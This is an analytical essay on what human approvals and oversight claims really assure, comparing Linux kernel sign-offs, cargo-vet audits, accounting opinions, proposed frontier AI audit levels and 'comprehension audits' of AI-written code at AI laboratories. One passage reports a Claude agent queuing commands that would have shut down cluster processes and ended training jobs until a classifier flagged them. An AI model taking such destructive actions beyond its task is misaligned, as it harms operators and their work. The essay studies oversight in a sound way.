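The Linux kernel project still expects contributors to be open about their tools, so the headline on Slashdot goes a little too far. The project's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks them to describe which tools they used, which parts of the patch these affected and how they tested the result. They must also understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. A maintainer who doubts that they can may ask for a more detailed explanation or extra testing.

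LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, quotes a meeting report saying that maintainers preferred to have this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see it there, but a cover letter is not normally part of the code's permanent history. Someone tracing a defect years later would have to search the email archives. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect.

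The rules for AI assistants that find and fix bugs require an assistant to state its scope in a more practical way, by reporting what it could not do, such as build or test its fix. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A maintainer who knows which test the assistant could not run can run it straight away.

### Approving one version for one purpose

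A program written in Rust may rely on hundreds of packages by people its developers have never met. Mozilla's cargo-vet tool checks whether someone the developers trust has audited each package. Each audit entry records who did the audit, the criteria they applied, and whether they audited an exact version or the changes from one version to another.

Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two levels. "Safe-to-run" means that a developer can run the package on their own computer without surprises such as secret cryptocurrency mining. "Safe-to-deploy" means that the package will not introduce a serious security vulnerability into software that strangers can send data to. Auditors do not have to check all of a package's logic to certify it as safe-to-deploy.

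Auditors can also add notes. Rust Digger, a website about Rust packages, hosts a copy of cargo-vet's own audit file. In it, one auditor writes that he manually checked a package's "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer has switched off some of Rust's protections against memory errors, and confirmed that they never copy data beyond its proper limits. A reader can learn from this note what he checked for and where he looked, which isn't possible with a GitHub approval that has no comment.

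Auditing only the change between versions saves a lot of time. At 200 lines an hour, a 10,000-line package would take 50 hours to read, but a 200-line update would take one. However, auditing the update is worth little unless someone has also audited the full package. Auditors who read only the update are also prone to miss defects that depend on code outside the change, as reviewers of Chromium OS were.

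Firefox's own audit file also contains much broader approvals. In one entry, Mozilla accepts versions of an audio package that one developer published between May 2019 and February 2026. According to the note, he wrote most of the package and Mozilla developers reviewed the rest. An approval like this can cover versions that do not exist yet when someone signs it. The entry at least makes clear that the approval expresses trust in a person.

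Developers of Google's Fuchsia operating system use cargo-vet to match review criteria to reviewers' expertise. Any trusted developer may approve a package as safe to run or deploy, but only specialist reviewers may rate the risk from its unsafe code. Other developers may give the lowest risk rating only if the package contains no unsafe code. Developers can also record that a package failed a criterion.

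A cargo-vet entry doesn't include how long the auditor spent or which lines they read. "Safe-to-deploy" is in one way a bolder claim than Reviewed-by, because the auditor predicts that the package will cause no serious vulnerability, while a kernel reviewer explicitly guarantees nothing. Mozilla's *Curating Your Audit Set* describes each entry as an organisation's seal of approval and lets the organisation decide what that means, so two companies may use the same words for quite different amounts of work.

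### What accountants sign

Accountants' professional standards tie the wording of a report to the work behind it. In an audit of a company's accounts, accountants test individual transactions, examine the company's internal controls and obtain evidence from outsiders such as banks. This gives reasonable assurance, which the standards define as high but not absolute. In a review, they mostly question managers and check whether the figures look plausible, which gives only limited assurance. Under agreed-upon procedures, they carry out checks settled with the client and report the results without an overall conclusion.

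| Engagement | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Audit, reasonable assurance | "present fairly, in all material respects" |
| Review, limited assurance | "nothing has come to our attention" |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "we found no exceptions" |
| Audit with a gap in the evidence | "except for the possible effects of" |
| Audit with too little evidence for any opinion | "we do not express an opinion" |

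The wording for a review resembles Reviewed-by, since both signers state that they know of no serious problem. An agreed-upon procedures report is closer to the note about unsafe blocks. Under American standards for these reports, accountants should not describe a procedure with vague words such as "check" or "test" unless they define them.

If something prevents an auditor from getting enough evidence, the auditor has to disclose that in the opinion itself. Suppose an auditor could not count the stock in one warehouse. If the possible error is material but confined to that stock, the opinion covers the accounts "except for" the error's possible effects. If the error could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor declines to give an opinion. US securities regulators generally do not accept either kind of report from a listed company, so managers have a strong reason to give the auditor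 access.

The word "material" also limits the claim. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from about 5% of profit before tax, so the threshold might be $500,000 for a company with a pre-tax profit of $10 million. They usually work to a lower figure because several smaller errors can add up to a material one.

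A threshold makes it possible to say something about the whole from a sample. Suppose customers owe the company $10 million, and the auditor picks 60 of those dollars at random and checks the invoice behind each one. If $500,000 of the total were false, each pick would have a 5% chance of hitting a false dollar. The chance of missing them all would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

So if all 60 are correct, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the false amount is below $500,000. If only 1% of the total were false, a sample of 60 would miss it 55% of the time, but an error that small is below the threshold.

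This method does not transfer well to code. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read 60 randomly chosen lines of the 600-line change in 18 minutes. If the reviewer recognised every flaw and found none, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 30 of the 600 lines were flawed. That is little reassurance when a single line can write passwords to a log file. Errors in accounts mostly add up, and small ones can be ignored, but the damage from a flaw in code depends little on its length.

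### Whether readers notice the difference

Accountants have worried since the 1970s about an "expectation gap" between what auditors undertake to do and what readers think they do. Epstein and Geiger (1994), in *Investor Views of Audit Assurance*, surveyed American investors and found that 47% wanted auditors to give absolute assurance about material errors, and more than 70% wanted it about fraud. No auditor offers absolute assurance. But these figures measure what investors wanted, and some investors may have known they were not getting it.

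Longer explanations do not seem to help much. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) reports an experiment with auditors and people who use accounts. Some participants saw a full audit report, which explained what auditors and managers are each responsible for, and others saw only the opinion. Auditors and users still disagreed clearly about the auditor's responsibilities, and the explanation did not narrow the gap.

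Experienced readers may be better at interpreting the type of opinion. In a 1979 study, Libby found no large differences between how bankers and auditors interpreted several kinds of audit report, including some with restricted scope. Bankers read such reports for a living and can lose money by misreading them. People who receive an insurer's denial letter or use an AI product don't have that practice, and often don't have the report either.

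None of these studies tested whether readers can distinguish limited from reasonable assurance when they see only one report. That is harder, because "nothing has come to our attention" sounds reassuring to anyone who doesn't know that stronger wording exists.

### Whether auditors do the work

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, inspects audits of listed companies. Its most serious finding about an individual audit is that the auditor signed the opinion without obtaining enough evidence to support it.

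| Share of inspected audits with such a deficiency | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 46% | 39% |
| The four largest US firms | 26% | 20% |

These percentages don't apply to audits in general, because the PCAOB chooses many of the audits it inspects, and the parts it looks at, for their risk. A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, because the auditor may have failed to test something that was correct.

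Even so, a substantial share of the inspected opinions lacked adequate support, although auditors have detailed standards, can lose their licences and know that inspectors may come. Precise wording tells readers what the signer claims to have done, but it takes an inspection to find out whether the signer did it.

The PCAOB can carry out such inspections because auditors must keep working papers that document their procedures and evidence. An inspector can compare the signed opinion with those papers. The only record behind a Reviewed-by tag is whatever comments the reviewer emailed.

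### Assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims, and assess its systems and practices against regulations, good industry practice and the company's own policies. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

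| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
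| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, auditors at AAL-2 and above would have deep access for months at least and could interview staff about how processes work in practice. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that a company has a review process but not that anyone follows it. GMAC Mortgage also had a process for its affidavits, but only a lawyer's questions established what the signer read.

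The levels mostly describe what an auditor could have checked, so they correspond to coverage in the estimate for code review. They do not include a detection rate. An auditor with months of access might still miss a dangerous behaviour in a model, and measuring how often that happens would require something like planted flaws. "Materially significant" is also harder to define here than in accounting, since a safety problem has no sum of money to compare with a threshold.

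Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. The kernel's rule about removing old tags and cargo-vet's exact version numbers serve the same purpose. AI companies have a greater need for such limits, because a change to a model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. The proposal therefore combines periodic audits of what changes slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring of what changes quickly.

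The audit reports would have a standard structure that includes the scope and the level of assurance. Boards and executives would get the full text, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version, for good security reasons. But if the summary left out the scope, readers would learn little more than that the company had been "audited", and evidence from accounting suggests many would take that word to mean more than it does. The public version should state the level of assurance and any restriction on the auditor's access, as an opinion on a company's accounts does.

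Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. Given the PCAOB's own findings, this part of the proposal is probably at least as important as the levels. Without inspections, a company and an auditor it pays could agree to call a brief check AAL-2, and outsiders could not tell.

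*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that, even at the higher levels, the auditors would not test whether a company's developers understand the AI-written work they approve.

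## Human approval inside AI laboratories

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report that AI now writes at least three quarters of their new code and that people approve, review or direct the work. Some of this code trains and tests the next AI models. A flaw that reaches a trained model may be hard to detect, and fixing it can mean training the model again.

### What the laboratories report

| Company | Code written by AI | What people do, according to the company |
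|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Engineers direct and review |
| Google | 75% of new code | Engineers approve |
| OpenAI | 80% | People set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems |

Anthropic's entries come from its *When AI builds itself*, and OpenAI's description of people's role comes from its *Research acceleration* (2026). The other figures come from public remarks by company leaders, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026).

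The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. But the quantity determines how much reviewers have to read. If engineers shared the reviewing equally and each spent half an hour a day on it in 2024, reading everything at the same speed would now take each engineer four hours a day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude, its AI model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is already the bottleneck.

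OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. At that ratio, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking agents would have about 39 minutes for each agent-workday. Some teams rely heavily on other safeguards. In a talk reported in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), OpenAI's Brian Yang described building the ChatGPT advertising product with no human-written code, with several layers of testing, isolated environments for the agents and reviews of pull requests in batches.

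The laboratories have begun to publish figures on how they use AI internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company can oversee and intervene in agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* article (November 2026) covers agent use, how researchers divide their time, lines of code changed and experiments run. As of October, Bodkin and colleagues had found no laboratory that published a measure of whether its staff understood what the agents produced.

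### Approving and understanding

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that Anthropic publishes. Claude "leads" work, under the definition, when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".

The definition doesn't require the human to understand the output. Suppose Claude writes a program that picks the best of several training runs. The supervisor sees that the tests pass, asks for one change and approves the result. That satisfies the definition, even if the supervisor couldn't explain what the program does when a run crashes halfway. Many supervisors at Anthropic probably understand much more, but the 26% doesn't measure how many do.

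Some AI laboratory staff have said publicly that they read little code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third step, where automated reviewers check the work and people step in only for exceptions. These are statements by individuals, not company policy, and Bodkin and colleagues quote them to support their own proposal.

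Figures on how often people intervene don't show how closely they examined the work either. Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often, and that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model graded the sessions, and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. This figure would rise if the code got better, but also if users stopped looking for mistakes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a similar measure from OpenAI, whose agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. That figure shows only how much help the agents needed.

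The distinction matters for laboratories' safety commitments. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing their own successors. An international group of AI scientists likewise said in a 2024 statement that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". A laboratory could meet the approval part of that condition by having a person click a button.

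An approver who doesn't understand a change can still confirm that the tests ran, that the change is the one somebody asked for, and that the team can undo it. Such an approval supports only those claims, but Bodkin and colleagues seem to go too far in calling approval without comprehension meaningless.

### The case for automated review

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged into the main code. The company tested it on old changes and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Anthropic says the engineers who wrote this code and missed these bugs are among the best in the field.

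The test used only bugs that human reviewers had missed, and the tool would have caught a third of them. This is good evidence that the tool adds something to human review, but it cannot show that the tool could replace reviewers. The tool would still have missed the other two thirds, and Anthropic gives no figure for the bugs that human reviewers caught and Claude would have missed.

Anthropic also uses the classifier that outperformed human testers on permission prompts to decide which individual actions its own coding agents may take. It describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of Anthropic's computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person on their fiftieth prompt of the day might well have approved them. Anthropic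 still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired and can read every line, so it solves the problem of having more code than people can read. If people can read only a tenth of the code, a laboratory that gave up automated review would leave the rest unread.

An AI reviewer can also check too little. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model review AI-written briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings. When the prompt gave the writer's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the stated rate was ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The study tested one model with a prompt that stated the costs of checking and of errors, so other reviewers may behave differently. The result is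 still a reason to test an automated reviewer with planted flaws instead of assuming that it always checks thoroughly.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Outsiders cannot see the laboratories' internal reviews, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI code on GitHub from 224 organisations. Of these, 179 are AI developers and 45 are larger organisations with notable AI projects. The study compared data from October 2025 to June 2026 with a baseline from January to March 2024, before coding agents were in common use.

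The researchers recognised AI-assisted changes by the traces that some tools leave, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. They counted a change as reviewed if at least one person other than the author submitted a formal review within eight weeks, so silent approvals count. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| Merged changes | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI use | June 2026, AI-assisted |
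|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a human review | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Same, weighted by contributors | about 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The review rate for changes without detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout, while the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap comes from counting every change equally, which lets a few very busy projects dominate the average. Weighting each project by its number of regular contributors removed the gap. So AI-assisted changes seem to be concentrated in busy projects that review less, and a typical project doesn't seem to review them less often than other changes. This fits the findings from the company that doubled its output, where AI-written changes were as likely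 as others to get a human review.

The researchers found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, while the laboratories report AI shares of 75% or more for their own code. So many changes in the "no detected AI use" column were probably AI-written too, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

The table also leaves out 42 accounts, which the researchers call fleet operators, that each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 76% to 68% with these accounts included, but only from 77.5% to 77.1% without them. A project could therefore report a steady review rate for its ordinary contributors while a growing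 part of its code received no human review. The researchers did not check whether these accounts used AI. In projects that were active throughout the study, the accounts' review rate was still 44% in June, so much of the fall comes from projects that were new or had previously been quiet.

Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% for AI-assisted ones. Most of the fall comes from longer changes. The average reviewed change grew by a factor of 1.6 without detected AI use and 2.1 with it, while comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Like the Cisco figures for defects per thousand lines, this measure falls when changes get longer, even if reviewers are just as attentive. Bodkin and colleagues read the fall as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention, which may also be right.

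The line counts also include generated files, and cleaner code or automated reviewers may have left people less to add. A comment on one line does not show that its writer understood the rest. Only 20% to 26% of merged changes had any inline human comment, so the measure does not show what happened in most reviews. The researchers treat such figures as a reason to look more closely at a piece of work and set no level at which understanding becomes inadequate.

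### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which would test whether people understand AI-written work by questioning them, as in the oral examination for a doctoral thesis. The auditors would be outsiders with the kind of long-term access to the laboratory that the second AI assurance level and above would provide.

The auditors first choose a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution may consist of hundreds of pull requests. The auditors pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that triples its output while its review comments dwindle. Then they study the code, results and decision records without telling the people responsible.

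Those people learn of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which must happen too soon for them to learn what they don't already know. The laboratory chooses who attends, but the auditors check the names against the project's history and can require others to come. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work is paused until it does.

The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers. The auditors ask follow-up questions and want to know what people understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since.

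The auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They expect thorough knowledge of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and reasonable familiarity with the findings. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field lacks that knowledge. For each important aspect, at least one contributor must be able to answer questions adequately.

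Under the proposal, after a failure the laboratory must halt the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal, but the halt stays in force during the appeal. The proposal forbids punishing individuals, partly to give them less reason to bluff.

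Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose program ranks training runs and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Coworkers had reviewed every pull request, and all the tests had passed. The team leader describes the design well and says that the program excludes runs that end early. When the auditor asks to see where the code does this, a coworker finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A crashed run could therefore rank first, and nobody present knows whether one ever has. The team fails the audit even though its review records were perfect.

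### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors pick n of them at random. The chance that all n pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a probability p of finding at least one failure, the auditors need 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ to equal p, which gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number. With a failure rate of 25% and a 99% chance of detection, n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 = 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so the answer is 17. The formula reproduces every number in the table that Bodkin and colleagues give.

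| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers assume that the auditors recognise poor understanding whenever they meet it, but nobody has measured how often they do. If they recognise it only half the time, and the true rate of poor understanding is 25%, then 12.5% of audits will record a failure. It would then take 17 audits to have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 35 to have a 99% chance.

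Finding one failure is also much easier than showing that failures are rare. If one of 17 audits finds a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be from below 1% to 29%. If none does, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 16% of its contributions would fail.

The general rule comes from the same equation with p set at 95%. To support the claim that the failure rate is below q, the number of audits, all of them clean, must be at least

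ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

Lijo uses this to ask when people can stop checking an AI's drafts. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes later. Checking stops being worthwhile once the share of drafts with an error falls below 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%. To support a claim that the share is that low, people would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

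| Random audits, all clean | Failure rate they rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16% or more |
| 22 | 13% or more |
| 60 | 5% or more |
| 352 | 0.85% or more |

Comprehension audits take far too long for a laboratory to run the 352 in the last row. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and laboratory staff about 150, not counting the time to bring the auditors in. At roughly 45 auditor hours each, 352 audits would take about 16,000 hours, or eight years of one person's work. By then the laboratory would have replaced its models many times, and results from one model and team are weak evidence about the next. With a realistic number of audits, a laboratory could find that poor understanding is common but could not establish that it is rare.

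### Objections to the proposal

No laboratory has piloted these audits. Bodkin and colleagues outline a three-month trial of 22 audits, which would have no power to stop releases. Two auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time, but they could agree and both be fooled. The researchers acknowledge that finding no gaps could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit doesn't detect ignorance. To help tell these apart, the laboratory could borrow from the experiments with planted flaws by including a few volunteers who had spent an afternoon studying somebody else's contribution, and checking whether the auditors noticed.

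The same test would show how well people can cram. Short notice and follow-up questions should make cramming hard for a contribution of hundreds of pull requests. But at 200 lines an hour, someone could read all of something like the 600-line change in three hours, and an AI tutor could shorten that. Someone who crams does end up understanding the work, but this happens only for the few contributions that the auditors select. The threat of an audit may do more good than the audit itself if it leads people to read the work before they approve it. The researchers cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

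Independence is a harder problem, because laboratories currently admit auditors by choice. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern, and METR could disclose that the redactions had happened. But outsiders still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The public version of a comprehension audit might similarly give a grade without the questions and answers behind it.

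METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. An auditor in that position has something to lose by failing a laboratory's most important project, even if nobody mentions it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour legally required audits by auditors the laboratory doesn't choose. Their proposal also leaves the laboratory's own leaders to enforce a halt while the auditors watch. A company racing a competitor to release a model would be under great pressure to find a reason the failed component didn't matter.

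Even a perfectly independent audit would test whether people understand their work, not whether they checked it. The programmer who designed the user registration page in the experiment by Braz and colleagues could explain its structure, database and error handling without ever having noticed that it wrote passwords to a log file. Bodkin and colleagues accept this limit. In their second fictional case, an engineer gets a strange result on one test, runs it again and reports only the second result. She doesn't know what went wrong the first time and can't justify leaving that result out. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because she understands what she did.

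A pass also applies to the team rather than the person who signed. Each question needs an answer from only one contributor, so a contribution can pass even if its approver could not have answered any of the questions.

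## What the cases share, and whether oversight claims should be narrowed

In most of these cases, a person approved a whole item and left no record of which parts they had examined.

| What someone approved | Speed or time per item | Measured detection | What the approval suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own program, in a training course | 200 lines an hour or slower | Just over half of defects | The author checked the code |
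| A short change with a planted security flaw | Varied | 3% to 65% without a security instruction, depending on the flaw | The change is safe to merge |
| A colleague's pull request, at the company that doubled its output | Not recorded | Not measured | A person reviewed the change |
| A dangerous command from a coding agent | Not reported | 13.6% | The user wanted the command to run |
| A US patent application | 19 hours on average | Unknown | The invention deserves a patent |
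| A cervical smear called negative | 4.8 minutes on average, at the legal limit | About 80% of abnormal slides | The slide shows no abnormal cells |
| A mortgage affidavit | About 72 seconds, averaged over all documents signed | Not measured | The signer knows the facts |
| An insurance denial | 1.2 seconds on average | Not measured | A doctor judged the claim |
| A listed company's accounts | Not reported | Not measured | The accounts contain no material error |
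| AI-written code at an AI laboratory | Not published | Not published | An engineer checked the code |

The detection rates for short code changes and dangerous commands are the most reliable, because they were measured using planted flaws. The figures for self-review and smears depend on somebody finding the missed cases later. Nobody has published a figure for most of the table.

The approvers also fell short for different reasons. Cigna's doctors lacked time, the testers who approved a dangerous command probably lacked attention, and the reviewers who missed the logged password were checking something else. Publishing how long each review took would have exposed Cigna's denials at once, but it would have done little about the dangerous commands, since a tester could truthfully claim to have looked at the whole command.

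Overstating a check is also riskier in some settings than in others. Jeffrey Stephan swore to his affidavits, and a judge ordered his employer to pay the opposing lawyer. A GitHub approval has no oath and hardly any wording, so it is hard to call false.

### Reasons to narrow the claim

People who rely on an oversight claim usually can't check the work themselves. A patient with a denial letter can't tell how long the doctor spent on it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on who should answer for harm caused by language models. It found that these studies tend to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it. Without those details, a reader can't tell how far to rely on the claim.

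People can also drop other safeguards because they wrongly believe that someone has checked. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this argument about the public sector. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. None of the documents that call for "meaningful" oversight define the term. He also found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. In the studies he cites, people who overrode an algorithm tended to make its decisions worse, so frequent overrides do not show that oversight is working.

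One of Green's main examples is *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores but relied on judges to correct for them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if judges may use it only when they would have chosen the same sentence anyway. To improve sentences, it has to influence them, and judges may not notice when it does. He argues that the court should have examined the program more closely instead of relying on judges.

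The case illustrates how a promise of oversight can replace scrutiny of the system, though Green doesn't measure how often this happens. He would probably consider narrower wording insufficient, because he wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works and to obtain public approval before they use an algorithm. Accurately reporting that a judge spent four minutes considering a score would not make the score any better, but it would make it harder to present the judge as the safeguard.

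Overstated claims can also harm the person who signed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame for a system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them because that tank stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room's designers had made the operators' mistakes likely.

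Aircraft autopilots are a closer parallel to sign-offs. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. All 228 people on board died. The autopilot had met its standard, so only the pilots could officially have failed. Yet research had long shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly. A full approval on every AI-written change could put the approver in the same position.

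Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, but the department's leaders had chosen a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports attributed them to a computer fault. Elish notes that investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became public. This suggests that early evidence about who controlled what can protect an operator. A statement of scope written at the time of approval would provide some of that evidence. However, Elish's examples concern public perceptions and do not show how courts would divide liability.

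Narrower claims also help the next reviewer decide where to look. Two approvers can divide a change between them only if the first records which lines they read.

### Objections to narrowing

"A human reviewed this" is a claim about inspection, and an organisation can narrow it without changing the sign-off or the responsibility that comes with it. Many engineers would say that a signature assigns responsibility without implying an inspection. The Signed-off-by line in Linux works this way, and developers who know the project understand it. An organisation needs somebody to answer for each change, and a bare approval may be enough for that.

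Responsibility also requires more than a signature. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The examples in the last column apply the paper's definitions.

| Condition | What it requires | Someone who would not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | A reviewer whose refusal does not stop the merge |
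| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | A user who approves a script without seeing its contents |
| Self-control | The person can stay attentive and act on a decision | A tired user answering the hundredth prompt of the day |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | A screener who rushes because the laboratory pays by the slide |

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who approves 600 lines of code in 15 minutes knows almost nothing about most of them. On this account, signing off cannot make the reviewer morally responsible for missing a flaw in the lines they didn't read, though they may well be responsible for approving those lines unread. The law may differ, and Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their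 definition as a legal one.

They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. Coverage and the detection rate help here because they roughly measure epistemic access. Intentions are harder to measure or control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, concedes that designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that more motivating and satisfying work would make good intentions more likely.

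A more worrying objection is that people who are allowed to write "I did not check this" will feel free not to check. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied a related question, whether accountability makes people check more. They had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into errors. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers analysed the results afterwards, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

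Other experiments are more favourable to accountability. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported a benefit among people who perceived themselves as accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared in the accountable condition. Accountability can improve checking, but imposing it doesn't reliably do so, which makes a signature requirement a weak guarantee that anybody looked.

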